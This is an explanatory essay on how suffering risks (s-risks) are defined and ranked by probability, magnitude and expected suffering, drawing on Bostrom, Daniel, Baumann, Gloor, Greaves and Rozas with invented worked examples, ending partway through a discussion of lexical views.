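# Ranking suffering-risk scenarios by probability and magnitude

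## What are s-risks, and why is it not enough to rank them by how bad they are?

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of the work on them comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out where money or effort does the most good. People in the movement who worry about the far future usually worry about human extinction, whereas an s-risk is a future in which a great many beings exist and suffer terribly.

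An s-risk, in Max Daniel's working definition, is a risk that intense suffering will spread across the cosmos, in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". He gave this definition in *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on the subject and was then called the Foundational Research Institute. Other writers set the threshold differently, but the general idea has stayed the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes futures with orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, possibly spread over trillions of sentient beings.

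How could anything like that happen? Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by cause. In an incidental s-risk the suffering is a by-product. Somebody pursues a goal by the most efficient means available, the means happen to hurt a vast number of beings, and whoever is in charge either doesn't care or won't pay for a gentler method. A future civilisation might, for instance, run enormous numbers of simulations to predict how others will behave, with simulated minds detailed enough to suffer. In an agential s-risk somebody wants the harm, as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology would. A natural s-risk needs no powerful agent at all: wild animals might live on many planets with the same hunger, disease and predation that wild animals on Earth live with now. (If humans had carried the animals there, Baumann would count the result as incidental.)

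Baumann says these are informed guesses, and he thinks that scenarios nobody has yet imagined may matter far more than all of his examples combined. Factory farming is a precedent of sorts for incidental s-risks, because the animals' suffering is a side effect of producing cheap meat. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk, though, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

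Many people who prioritize s-risks hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views on which reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, matters much more than other goals such as creating happiness. On some of these views, enough good can outweigh an increase in suffering, but on others, including negative utilitarianism, no amount of good can outweigh the worst kinds of suffering.

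People don't need such a view to want to prevent s-risks, since almost everybody agrees that suffering is bad, other things being equal. But time and money are limited, so anyone who wants to prevent them has to decide which scenarios to worry about most.

### Scope, severity and magnitude

A ranking can start with how bad each scenario would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk most of this literature uses, drew a grid for such comparisons. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by what Bostrom then called intensity, how badly each member of the group would fare. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes six boxes. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. The global and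 terminal box contains only existential risks, which Bostrom defines as those that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives a later, finer version of the grid. Scope now extends beyond global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Intensity is renamed severity and has three levels, which are imperceptible (such as the loss of one hair), endurable and crushing. Bostrom also added a label in brackets at the far end of each axis, cosmic for scope and hellish for severity. He explained in a note that a cosmic risk would destroy the potential of the whole reachable part of the universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Hellish severity would cover states much worse than death, if there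 are any. He called both of these conceptual possibilities and did not pursue them.

Daniel put s-risks in that bracketed corner. He used "cosmic" slightly differently from Bostrom, to mean a universe full of sentient beings who are all at risk rather than one in which minds never arise. To illustrate severity, he asked his audience to compare a fatal car crash with being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape, which is arguably worse. He also borrowed a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a technician breaks the will of Greta, an uploaded human mind, by speeding up her time so that she sits through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Greta's case is very severe, but it is not an s-risk because it affects only one mind. It would be an s-risk if it were multiplied by many orders of magnitude.

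A ranking needs more than a position on a grid, because two scenarios can both be cosmic and hellish and still differ a millionfold. What it needs is the magnitude of each scenario, the total amount of suffering it would contain if it happened. In the simplest case, where *n* beings all suffer with the same severity *s* for the same time *t*, the magnitude is

M = n × s × t.

A billion beings in pain for a thousand years suffer the same total as a trillion beings in the same pain for one year, if severity can be treated as a number to multiply, which is a large assumption. Bostrom's grid has no separate axis for duration, though the generational steps of scope include some of it. Duration can still matter a great deal. In one of Daniel's toy examples, a superintelligent AI shuts itself down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to protect humanity from extinction, but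 it would end suffering that might otherwise go on for billions of years.

Scope can grow even more than duration. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. If future minds run mainly on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives. He was estimating how much would be lost through extinction and assumed the lives would be worth living, but the numbers would be the same if the lives were dreadful.

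### The argument from the worst risks

Daniel described and rejected a tempting argument for working on s-risks, based on their position in the far corner of the grid. He did not claim that anyone had made it.

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. Therefore, the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

The second premise follows from Daniel's definition of s-risks as the risks with the largest scope and severity. The first premise fails because it ignores probability. A meteorite through the roof is worse than a broken ankle on the front steps, but sensible people still salt the steps because a fall is much more likely.

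Daniel points out that the premise leaves out probability, tractability and neglectedness. If s-risks had no chance of happening, there would be nothing to prevent. Tractability is how much a given effort would change the outcome, and if nothing anyone did could make a difference, trying would be pointless. Neglectedness matters because, as DiGiovanni notes, the best opportunities are more likely to be still open where few people are working on a problem. Of the three, only probability is part of assessing the scenario itself, since the other two depend on what people can do and what others are already doing.

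Someone could defend the argument by broadening "worst" to include probability and the other factors. The first premise then looks much more plausible, but the second no longer follows from the definition of an s-risk, so we would have to investigate whether it is true. The argument only looks compelling if "worst" changes meaning between the two premises.

The first premise can also be read as a value judgment that we may have a special reason to avert the worst possible outcomes, whatever else we expect to happen. Daniel set this reading aside and doubted that it could support the argument by itself. His doubt is understandable, because even someone who cares only about the worst outcomes has to ask which of them could really occur.

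Risk researchers already know this. Bostrom said in 2002 that probability could be added to his grid as a third dimension. He thought that if two risks are otherwise similar, we should take more seriously the one that is fairly likely to happen and whose probability we can affect. In 2013 he wrote that risks become more serious toward the far corner of the grid if probability is held constant, a condition the flawed argument leaves out.

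Daniel was writing about comparing s-risks with everything else, but people can make the same mistake when comparing one s-risk with another, by ranking scenarios by how horrible they are to imagine. Baumann avoids this when he says that natural s-risks seem less worrying than the other two types. Both of his reasons concern probability. Nobody has observed life beyond Earth, and he sees little cause to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. He doesn't claim that wild animals on a billion planets would suffer less than simulated minds.

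The worst s-risks may well be the least likely. If so, ranking s-risks by badness alone will put the most improbable scenarios at the top. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and he grants that this counts against prioritizing them, at least for people who expect the future to be very good on the whole. Daniel thought that s-risks taken together are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The two claims are compatible because the worst s-risks are only some of the s-risks.

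### Expected suffering

The standard remedy is to multiply how bad a scenario would be by its probability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) points out that "risk" in ordinary speech sometimes means just the chance that something bad happens, but in a more technical sense it means the probability of an event times its consequences. The paper's example is a chatbot used in medical consultations. If it gives incorrect advice 1% of the time, and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

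The same can be done for suffering. Take a list of scenarios, at most one of which can happen, and let *pᵢ* be the probability of scenario *i* and *Mᵢ* its magnitude. Then

expected suffering = p₁M₁ + p₂M₂ + p₃M₃ + … = Σ pᵢMᵢ.

This is an average over all the ways the future could go, with each possibility weighted by its probability.

The word "expected" has an everyday meaning and a statistical one, and they are easy to confuse. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent considers physics experiments that have a tiny probability of destroying the Earth. In the everyday sense, we expect such an experiment to kill nobody, because that is by far the most likely result. The statistical expectation is the probability of catastrophe times the world's population, which Kent took to be about 6 billion, so even a one in 6 billion chance gives an expectation of one death.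 Kent argues that nobody would call an experiment's safety implications negligible if they expected it, in the everyday sense, to kill someone.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a modest reason for letting expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size, guide priorities. The paper discusses the remote possibility that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the planet. Some people think we should simply go by the expected loss. Others are averse to risk and think a gamble with a terrible downside is worse than its average. On either view, a probability *p* of losing 6.5 billion lives is at least as bad as the certain loss of 6.5 billion times *p* lives, so the expected loss sets a minimum for how seriously to take the risk. Someone who thinks we may ignore very small probabilities altogether will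 reject this minimum too, which is a serious position but one that needs some argument.

A related formula separates the two ingredients. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write it as

E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E].

Here *L* is the loss, which is never negative, and *E* is an event outside of which the loss is zero. (The E before the square brackets instead stands for "expected value".) The left side is the expected loss, and the right side is the probability of the event times the average loss given that it occurs. The two sides are equal because the expected loss is the sum of a part where the event happens and a part where it doesn't, and the second part is zero. If the loss would be the same however the event came about, the right side is just probability times loss. If the loss could vary, the second factor is an average that can hide a lot of variation.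 Sienicki and Sienicki add that the formula separates likelihood from severity without supplying a number for either.

### Four scenarios

A small example with four scenarios, A, B, C and D, shows how much the possible rankings can differ. The numbers are invented and should not be read as estimates. At most one of the scenarios happens. One unit of magnitude equals all the suffering on Earth so far.

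| Scenario | Probability | Magnitude (units) | Expected suffering (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 |
| C | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| D | 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 0.610001 | | 11,200.5 |

The remaining probability, a little under 0.39, goes to futures with no suffering. This is unrealistic, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

From most to least probable, the scenarios are A, B, C, D. Ranking them by magnitude reverses the order to D, C, B, A. Ranking them by expected suffering gives C, D, B, A, which matches neither. Scenario C ranks second by magnitude and third by probability, but accounts for about 89% of the expected suffering in the table.

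D is a thousand times worse than C but ten thousand times less likely, so it contributes only a tenth as much. D would still rank first under Daniel's rejected argument. Ranking by probability alone would put A first, because it is half a million times more likely than D, but A contributes only half a unit out of more than eleven thousand.

The formula from Sienicki and Sienicki gives the same total. It multiplies the probability that one of the four scenarios happens (0.610001) by the average magnitude if one does (about 18,361 units), which comes to 11,200.5. No scenario in the table has a magnitude near 18,361, so a planner who prepared for "the average s-risk" would be preparing for an outcome that isn't one of the four.

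The top of the ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. D would tie with C if its probability were one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a million, or if its magnitude were ten times greater. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between those two probabilities, yet it determines whether C alone ranks first.

Under Daniel's working definition, an s-risk must involve suffering that vastly exceeds all past suffering on Earth. Scenario A, the most likely scenario in the table, would only equal that amount, so it is not an s-risk.

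## How bad, and how likely, must a scenario be to count as an s-risk?

Scenario A is not an s-risk on Daniel's definition. It would count on a looser definition, and even D might not count on a stricter one. Writers on s-risks set the threshold in two main ways. Some use an absolute threshold, comparing a scenario's magnitude with a fixed amount of suffering. Others use a relative threshold, comparing it with the suffering they expect the future to contain, so whether a scenario counts depends partly on what else might happen.

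### Absolute thresholds

A year before Daniel's talk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set almost the same threshold in the original text of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They wanted a separate term because Bostrom's "existential risk" covers events that either end humanity or lead to vast suffering, and because many people used it as if it meant only extinction. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours also reserves "s-risk" for risks of "vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far".

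Baumann's "several orders of magnitude" is relative to *current* suffering, which is presumably a rate, the amount that beings suffer per year now. Daniel's baseline is a total, all suffering so far, so the two thresholds can differ greatly. Suppose a future society multiplied the present yearly amount by a thousand and kept this up for a century. Three orders of magnitude is arguably "several", so Baumann could call this an s-risk. Over the century, that adds up to 100,000 years of suffering at today's rate. If wild animals have suffered at something like today's rate for 100 million years, this is about a thousandth of Earth's total so far, and Daniel would have to exclude it. Today's factory farming doesn't count as an s-risk on either baseline.

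The definitions also differ on severity. Daniel required severe suffering. Mat Rozas, discussing Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) in *Review of the book*, writes that Baumann's later definition refers to astronomical amounts of total suffering on an unprecedented scale. Rozas objects to this definition partly because it could include a future in which a vast number of beings each suffer very mildly.

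None of these thresholds depends on how much happiness a scenario contains. In a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk revised in 2019, Daniel imagined a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. This would be an s-risk on his definition. Some people would think the happiness outweighs the suffering, so they would call this future a success for humanity and not an existential risk.

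Scenarios B, C and D also count as s-risks however unlikely they are. D would remain an s-risk if its probability fell from one in a million to one in a trillion. This is reasonable if the term describes a kind of event, just as an asteroid's size doesn't depend on where it is heading. But calling a scenario an s-risk doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to work on it.

### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk changed its definition

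In late 2018, in *Launching the EAF Fund*, the Effective Altruism Foundation, which then ran what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, announced a new grant fund to address "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from artificial intelligence. One reader found this wording very odd, because the organisation had elsewhere given an example of an s-risk in which the future contains 10³⁵ happy and 10²⁵ unhappy individuals. The reader thought such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome" and saw no reason to prevent it.

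The example easily passes an absolute threshold based on the number of victims, since it would contain more than 100 trillion times as many unhappy beings as the number of land animals killed for meat in 2020. But it would also contain ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. At that ratio, a planet with Earth's present population would have, on average, less than one unhappy inhabitant.

One of the fund's managers replied that the organisation was already considering a "more intuitive and cooperative" definition. The manager suggested that the term might cover only the few percent of scenarios that account for most expected suffering, assuming a few scenarios do. This manager personally regarded extinction as less bad than the future in the example, while a colleague agreed with the reader. Both were willing for the fund to avoid projects that were slightly good on some plausible moral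 views and very bad on others. They changed the mission to reducing "the worst s-risks", which addressed the immediate complaint but left the definition unchanged for the time being.

A commenter on the organisation's research agenda had a different problem with the old boundary. They could easily think of clear s-risks but couldn't tell where the category ended. In the future of 1950s science fiction, for example, a slightly more competent humanity settles a great many planets and turns each into something like a second Earth. With enough planets, total suffering would vastly exceed all past suffering, even if no planet were worse than Earth is now.

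The Center then adopted a relative threshold, redefining s-risks as risks of events "that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. The announcement opened with "We at CLR", so it probably came on or after 6 March 2020, when the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) took that name. Althaus and Gloor (2019) still warned of "astronomical quantities of suffering" in the abstract of *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, a later version of their article.

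The change is easy to miss because the Center put the new wording into its old publications. Althaus and Gloor's 2016 article now contains the new definition, but the Center dates its last edit to August 2019. The Center also put the new definition at the top of Daniel's 2017 talk and left his original definition further down. DiGiovanni quotes the new wording and credits it to the 2016 article. A writer who cites that article for the definition of an s-risk could therefore mean either the old definition or the new one.

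The new definition may not answer the reader's complaint. The reader cared about how much happiness came with the suffering, but the Center on Long-Term Risk now compares suffering with other suffering, so the 10³⁵ happy beings still have no effect. The Center has kept the case in the article as an example of an s-risk. DiGiovanni comes closer to answering the complaint in his summary, where he refers to suffering that is significant relative to the scale of the long-term future as a whole. If that scale includes everybody who will ever live, one unhappy being in ten billion looks insignificant.

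Gloor later gave a different reason for the relative threshold. He wanted s-risks to be a top priority for anyone who focuses on suffering and on the long-term future, provided that something can be done about them. An absolute threshold can't guarantee this, because Scenario B easily passes one but contributes only 1.8% of the expected suffering in the four scenarios. Gloor kept both thresholds, so the suffering must be astronomical in scope, for instance more than Earth has seen so far, and also significant compared with other sources of expected suffering.

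In the new definition, the Center also limits the comparison to "action-relevant" suffering, because the suffering that people can influence might turn out to be tiny compared with the suffering they can't. Suppose beings in galaxies that nobody from Earth will ever reach can be expected to suffer a billion units. If the comparison included them, C's 10,000 expected units would look trivial, and so would everything else in the table. Baumann handles the same problem without changing the definition. According to Rozas, he counts suffering in unreachable parts of the universe as an s-risk, but one that we should ignore because we can't influence it.

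Gloor says that the Center's definition leaves open how tractable a risk is. It does leave open how much a given effort would achieve, but anyone applying it must first decide which suffering people can influence at all.

### A catastrophe that is almost certain

Another commenter on *Launching the EAF Fund* considered several readings of what has to be significant relative to expected future suffering. Let *S* be the expected future suffering and *K* an event that might cause a great deal of suffering. On the first reading, *K* is an s-risk if its occurrence would raise expected suffering significantly above *S*.

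The commenter objected that this goes wrong if *K* is almost certain. Say *K* has a probability of 99.9999999% and a magnitude of a million units, and nothing else will cause suffering. Then *S* is already 999,999.999 units. If *K* happens, expected suffering rises by only a thousandth of a unit, to 1,000,000. So *K* would not be an s-risk, even though it would be terrible and is almost certain to happen.

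On the commenter's second reading, we compare the future in which *K* happens with the future in which it doesn't. The difference is a million units, about as large as *S* itself, so *K* counts as an s-risk. The commenter also suggested comparing *K* with the suffering we expect from other causes, which might be more intuitive. *K* counts on that reading too.

The same problem comes up for existential risk. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. If this means the value actually lost, the definition covers some surprising events. Helping somebody across the road could affect who is born later and so happen to lead to a permanent dictatorship a century afterwards. On this definition, helping them was an existential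 catastrophe. Greaves doesn't think that's a decisive objection, since nobody could have known, but it is a reason to look at expected value instead. One of her candidate definitions then says that *K* is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | K] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]).

Here *V* is the value of the future, *X* is immediate but painless human extinction, and α is a large fraction. Learning that *K* happens must lower the expected value of the future by more than α times as much as learning that *X* happens would.

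Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everybody has known this ever since. By 2023 the takeover is part of the evidence, so E[V] and E[V | K] are the same and the left side is zero. The takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe, for the same reason that the almost certain event was not an s-risk. Greaves replies that we can judge the takeover by what people knew before it happened. She also notes that philosophers of science have a similar puzzle about how already known evidence can support a theory, and she expects a solution to one to carry over to the other. Her reply works well for a past catastrophe but helps less with a future one, since people who want to prevent it have to go by what they know now. For them the second forum reading is more useful.

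In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has taken over and people hope to overthrow it. Only its inner circle knows that advanced AI has made it permanent. If everyone else found out, their expected value for the future would collapse, so on the formula above the *discovery* could be an existential catastrophe. Greaves would prefer to say that it is only evidence of one, so she replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with ones that reflect what the discovery would cause, not what it would reveal. The same distinction applies to the words "bring about" in the Center's definition. A convincing report that a horrible future is coming would greatly increase expected suffering, but it would not be an s-risk unless it also caused some of that suffering.

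### Does the definition already include probability?

Gloor claimed that s-risks are always a top priority if they are tractable. An objector asked whether they must also be likely enough, since someone might think that s-risks are tractable but so unlikely that it makes more sense to help animals alive today. The objector thought this view would probably be very wrong, but wanted to confirm that the definition makes no claim about likelihood.

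Gloor said this was probably the best way to think of it, but then partly took it back. He pointed out that we have to compare a source of suffering with all the others by probability times magnitude to find out whether it is significant, so one could argue that the definition implicitly includes probability. He didn't think this settled much, because people would then disagree about how much suffering to expect. He conceded that the definition "isn't rigorous enough to withstand lots of scrutiny" but still found it useful as a pointer.

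Whether a scenario counts as an s-risk can depend on how we read the definition. On what we can call the magnitude reading, a scenario is an s-risk if the suffering it would contain if it happened is significant compared with total expected suffering. On the expected-suffering reading, the scenario's probability times its magnitude must be significant compared with that total. The Center didn't put a number on "significant", so we'll use 10% as an example.

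Suppose researchers learn something that raises D's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. The extra probability comes from futures with no suffering, so A, B and C do not change. D's expected suffering rises from 1,000 units to 100,000, and the total rises from 11,200.5 to 110,200.5. The table shows each scenario's magnitude and its share of total expected suffering before and after the change.

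| Scenario | Magnitude, before | Magnitude, after | Expected suffering, before | Expected suffering, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| B | 18% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| C | 89 times the total | 9 times the total | 89% | 9% |
| D | 89,000 times the total | 9,100 times the total | 8.9% | 91% |

On the magnitude reading, B, C and D are s-risks at first. After the news about D, B falls from 18% to 1.8% and no longer counts as one. On the expected-suffering reading, only C is an s-risk at first. After the news, C falls from 89% to 9% and stops being one, and D becomes one instead.

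Nothing about B or C has changed. A team could spend ten years working on C and then learn that C no longer counts as an s-risk, because somebody else has published a better estimate of D. The forum commenter who discussed the almost certain catastrophe also noticed that an event can stop being an s-risk because our credence in a second, unrelated event goes up. The commenter guessed that some people would find this unintuitive but thought it depended on one's perspective.

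I think the threshold for counting as an s-risk depends on what the definition is for, and the result is at least half right for deciding what to do next.

D's 100,000 expected units are a good reason to look at it. But C still contributes 10,000 expected units, so there is as much reason to prevent it as there was before we considered D.

Another drawback of the magnitude reading is that a low probability can never disqualify a scenario. D would still count as an s-risk at a probability of one in a trillion. The reading therefore can't be the definition Gloor wanted, on which every tractable s-risk is a top priority.

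The expected-suffering reading does better there, but its results depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we return to the original numbers and split C into ten equally likely variants, perhaps according to which technology causes the suffering, each has a probability of 0.001 and a magnitude of a million units. Each therefore contributes 1,000 units, or 8.9% of the total. D also contributes 8.9%, and A and B contribute much less. No scenario reaches 10%, so none counts as an s-risk, although the future is exactly as dangerous as before. The magnitude reading doesn't have this problem, because each variant would be as bad as C if it happened.

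Greaves's threshold is also relative, but human extinction would meet it however valuable humanity's future is, because extinction would destroy nearly all of that value. If we became more optimistic about the future, the loss from extinction would grow along with the threshold. C's magnitude doesn't grow when D becomes more likely, so C can fall below the s-risk threshold.

### What is a threshold for?

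Rozas doubts that anyone can find the exact point at which a bad future becomes an s-risk. Hurting a finger tomorrow morning is not an s-risk, and suffering that spreads throughout the galaxy is. The rise of industrial animal farming is less clear-cut. Baumann's definition excludes it, which Rozas finds too restrictive. He prefers to define s-risks as possible future scenarios that may bring about "substantial amounts of ...". In a note, he offers an alternative for people who think things other than suffering and happiness also matter, which defines s-risks as scenarios that are highly disvaluable in expectation.

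"Substantial" is no more precise than "astronomical", so Rozas hasn't found the exact threshold either, but he has lowered it so that both scenario A and something like a new form of factory farming could count. He thinks this is useful in practice because people who don't want tiny probabilities of enormous disasters to determine their priorities could then work on likelier and less severe s-risks. His second version makes probability part of the definition. A would probably meet that one too, since its expected suffering, though much smaller than that of B, C and D, is half of all the suffering on Earth so far.

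Greaves suggests that α could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks a vague threshold is desirable because the concept of an existential catastrophe is itself vague. That seems a fair reply to Rozas if we only want a name for a field of research, because hardly anyone needs to know whether a borderline case belongs to the field.

In a forum discussion about terminology, a researcher who had worked on s-risks proposed another threshold: enough suffering to make the value of the whole future negative. Happiness does matter under this definition, and most people would no longer count the future with 10³⁵ happy beings as an s-risk. But the researcher didn't think much depended on the exact line, because s-risks have no equivalent of the sharp break between disasters humanity can recover from and those it can't, which sets existential risks apart. A risk just below the line therefore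 deserves the same treatment as one just above it. The person who had asked about the terminology then said they had probably wasted time on whether a particular danger was an s-risk, and should have written about the danger instead.

An absolute threshold is useful for naming a field because it stays fixed. Two people writing ten years apart can mean the same thing by "s-risk" even if all their probability estimates have changed in between. A relative threshold is meant to build priorities into the name, but the scenarios the name covers then have to change whenever the priorities do.

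A ranking by expected suffering already contains those priorities. Applying the 10% cut to the original numbers keeps only C and discards the fact that D missed the cut by about 120 units while B missed it by about 920. When D becomes more likely, it moves to the top of the ranking and C moves to second place, still with 10,000 units. If people ruled out C, D would account for 83% of the remaining expected suffering in the original table and B for 17%, so both would become s-risks under the 10% cut, whereas in the ranking each would only move up one place.

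A ranking doesn't need a threshold, because researchers can put a scenario at the bottom of the list without deciding whether it is an s-risk. People who use the ranking may still want a cut-off, since researchers can't study every scenario in detail and donors want to know what a fund will spend their money on. The cut-off should apply to groups of related scenarios. Otherwise, a large danger could be overlooked because someone had divided it into ten small ones.

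## How is the magnitude of suffering in a scenario measured?

Scenario C's million units were an invention. For a real scenario, somebody has to estimate the magnitude, usually by estimating its parts and multiplying them. The formula M = n × s × t treated all the beings as alike. A real future would probably contain many kinds of being, some of which might not be able to suffer at all, so we need a sum over the kinds:

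M = Σ wₖ × nₖ × sₖ × tₖ.

Here *nₖ* beings of kind *k* suffer for time *tₖ* with intensity *sₖ*, meaning how bad each moment feels. The weight *wₖ* is how much their suffering counts compared with equally intense human suffering, and it is 0 for beings that feel nothing.

### What each part can add

People know most about the number of beings, at least for the past. Half a century of growth in the meat industry multiplied the number of land animals killed each year by at most about seven, less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Astronomical numbers would need another cause, and Rozas reports two possibilities from Baumann's book. A civilisation might settle space, or it might learn to make artificial sentient beings so cheaply that experimenting on vast numbers of them becomes the best way to get certain scientific results. Bostrom calculates that 10¹⁶ future lives could exist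 on Earth and 10⁵² on computers, a difference of 36 orders of magnitude, but nobody knows how much of that capacity a future civilisation would use or how many of the minds would suffer.

Duration adds less. Bostrom's figures already cover all future lives, so multiplying them by a billion years would count duration twice. If we start from the number of beings alive at one time, we need to estimate duration separately. The 1,000 years and the billions of years in Daniel's shutdown example differ by at least six orders of magnitude. The formula should use the time a being experiences, which can differ from clock time. If Greta, the uploaded mind from *Black Mirror*, sat through six months of solitary confinement in five seconds of the technician's time, her time ran about three million times faster than his.

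Intensity is much harder to quantify. People can rate their own pain on a scale, but the ratings only put pains in order. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, points out that a pain rated 100 is not made up of 100 mild pains in the way that 100 dollars is made up of 100 single dollars. Suppose ten beings each have a pain rated 3 and two others each have a pain rated 9, all for an hour. Multiplying the rating by the number of beings gives 30 for the ten and 18 for the two, so the ten seem worse off as a group. If we square each rating first, the pains stay in the same order, but the totals become 90 for the ten and 162 for the two, so the two seem worse off. The ratings alone are not enough to determine which calculation is right.

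When beings can't report their pain, even ranking them by how much they suffer is uncertain. Vinding notes in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (2022) that a severely depressed person may not look very unhappy, and a patient who wakes up in agony during surgery may look unconscious. Our uncertainty is greater for birds, fish and insects, and greater still for new kinds of mind.

The intensity of suffering might add very little to a scenario's magnitude, or more than all other factors combined. If torment is 100 times as bad as mild pain, intensity adds two orders of magnitude. But Vinding describes a view on which badness rises so steeply that one instance of the most extreme suffering is worse than all the mild suffering that could physically exist. Using Bostrom's lower bound on the number of possible lives, that one instance would have to be worse than at least 10⁵² lifetimes of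 mild headache. Better measurements of pain would not settle which view is right, because the disagreement is partly about values.

The weight reflects both whether a being feels anything and how much its feelings count. DiGiovanni says that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, but that philosophers dispute this. A 10% chance of sentience lowers the expected suffering by one order of magnitude, and a one in a million chance lowers it by six. Even six is small compared with the 36 orders of magnitude between Bostrom's two figures. Anyone who thinks that insects feel pain less intensely than humans do should count this under either intensity or weight, because counting it under both would discount the insects twice.

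Errors in the parts multiply too. Suppose researchers got C's million units by assuming a thousand times as many sufferers as Earth has had so far, each suffering for a hundred times as long and ten times as intensely. If all three estimates are ten times too high, C's magnitude is only 1,000 units. Its expected suffering falls from 10,000 units to 10, and C drops from first to third, behind D and B.

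### Total suffering and net welfare

The formula leaves out happiness. Someone could instead measure net welfare, which is happiness minus suffering, and the two measures give very different pictures of Althaus and Gloor's future with 10³⁵ happy and 10²⁵ unhappy beings. If each happy being counts as one point of happiness and each unhappy being as one point of suffering, total suffering is a vast 10²⁵ points. Net welfare is 10³⁵ − 10²⁵ points, which is still 99.99999999% of what it would be without the unhappy beings.

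To subtract suffering from happiness, we need an exchange rate, the number of points of happiness that make up for one point of suffering. The calculation above used a rate of one. At a rate of a million, net welfare is still 99.99% of 10³⁵ points, and it becomes negative only if the rate is above ten billion. On views where no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, there is no such rate.

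Althaus and Gloor's future is ten times worse by total suffering than one that contains only 10²⁴ unhappy beings. But it is far better by net welfare, unless suffering is weighted extremely heavily relative to happiness.

The two measures differ less on what to prevent. Althaus and Gloor describe an event that would create 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains the happy ones. The happy beings exist whether or not the event happens, so preventing it reduces total suffering by 10²⁵ points and, at an exchange rate of one, also raises net welfare by 10²⁵ points. The measures conflict if preventing the suffering would also prevent some of the happiness, for example because the only way to do it is to stop anyone from settling space.

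Rozas describes a difficult case for people who measure magnitude by total suffering. He imagines that we expand throughout the universe and everybody has an amazing life, except for a very mild unpleasant sensation that lasts a few minutes. On Baumann's definition, this future is a very serious s-risk.

If Rozas's future has 10³⁵ inhabitants who each feel the mild sensation for five minutes, it contains 5 × 10³⁵ minutes of that sensation. Another future might have 10²⁵ beings who are each in torment for fifty years, or about 26 million minutes. If a minute of torment is 100 times as bad as a minute of the mild sensation, the torment is equivalent to about 2.6 × 10³⁴ minutes of the mild sensation. By this count, the future full of amazing lives contains about 19 times as much suffering as the one with the torment.

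Rozas suggests two alternatives: looking at average well-being, or counting the lives in which the bad outweighs the good. He grants that both have unpalatable implications, but doubts that those of counting total suffering are the least bad. On the average view, a world where everybody is in torment improves if we add beings whose torment is slightly less bad, because they raise the average. Counting bad lives gives Rozas's future a score of zero, which seems right. But it leaves out a month of torture in an otherwise good life, and it counts a life slightly worse than nothing the same as fifty years of torment.

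A defender of counting total suffering can reply that torment is much more than 100 times as bad as a mild sensation. In the example, the torment future is worse if the ratio exceeds about 1,900, and many people would put the ratio far higher. But at any fixed ratio, Rozas's future would again contain more total suffering if it had enough extra inhabitants.

Another reply is to accept the result and distrust our reaction to it, since nobody can imagine 10³⁵ of anything. Our concern tends not to grow in proportion to the numbers, which psychologists call scope neglect. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* accepts that scope neglect may affect these comparisons. But it may distort our judgments of both many mild discomforts and extreme suffering, so it doesn't follow that we underestimate the discomforts by comparison. Scope neglect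 is a reason to trust our intuitions about such numbers less, but it doesn't show what the right ratio is.

### Lexical views

People who think that no ratio is high enough hold a lexical view, on which some amount of extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering, however many beings experience it and however long it lasts. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. On this view, Rozas's future, whatever its population, would be less bad than a single case of torment.

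The usual objection is a continuum argument. A pain slightly less intense than torture would surely be worse than an hour of torture if it lasted long enough, and an even milder pain that lasted longer still would be worse than that. After enough steps, we arrive at a mild discomfort that lasts for an immense time and is worse than the hour of torture.

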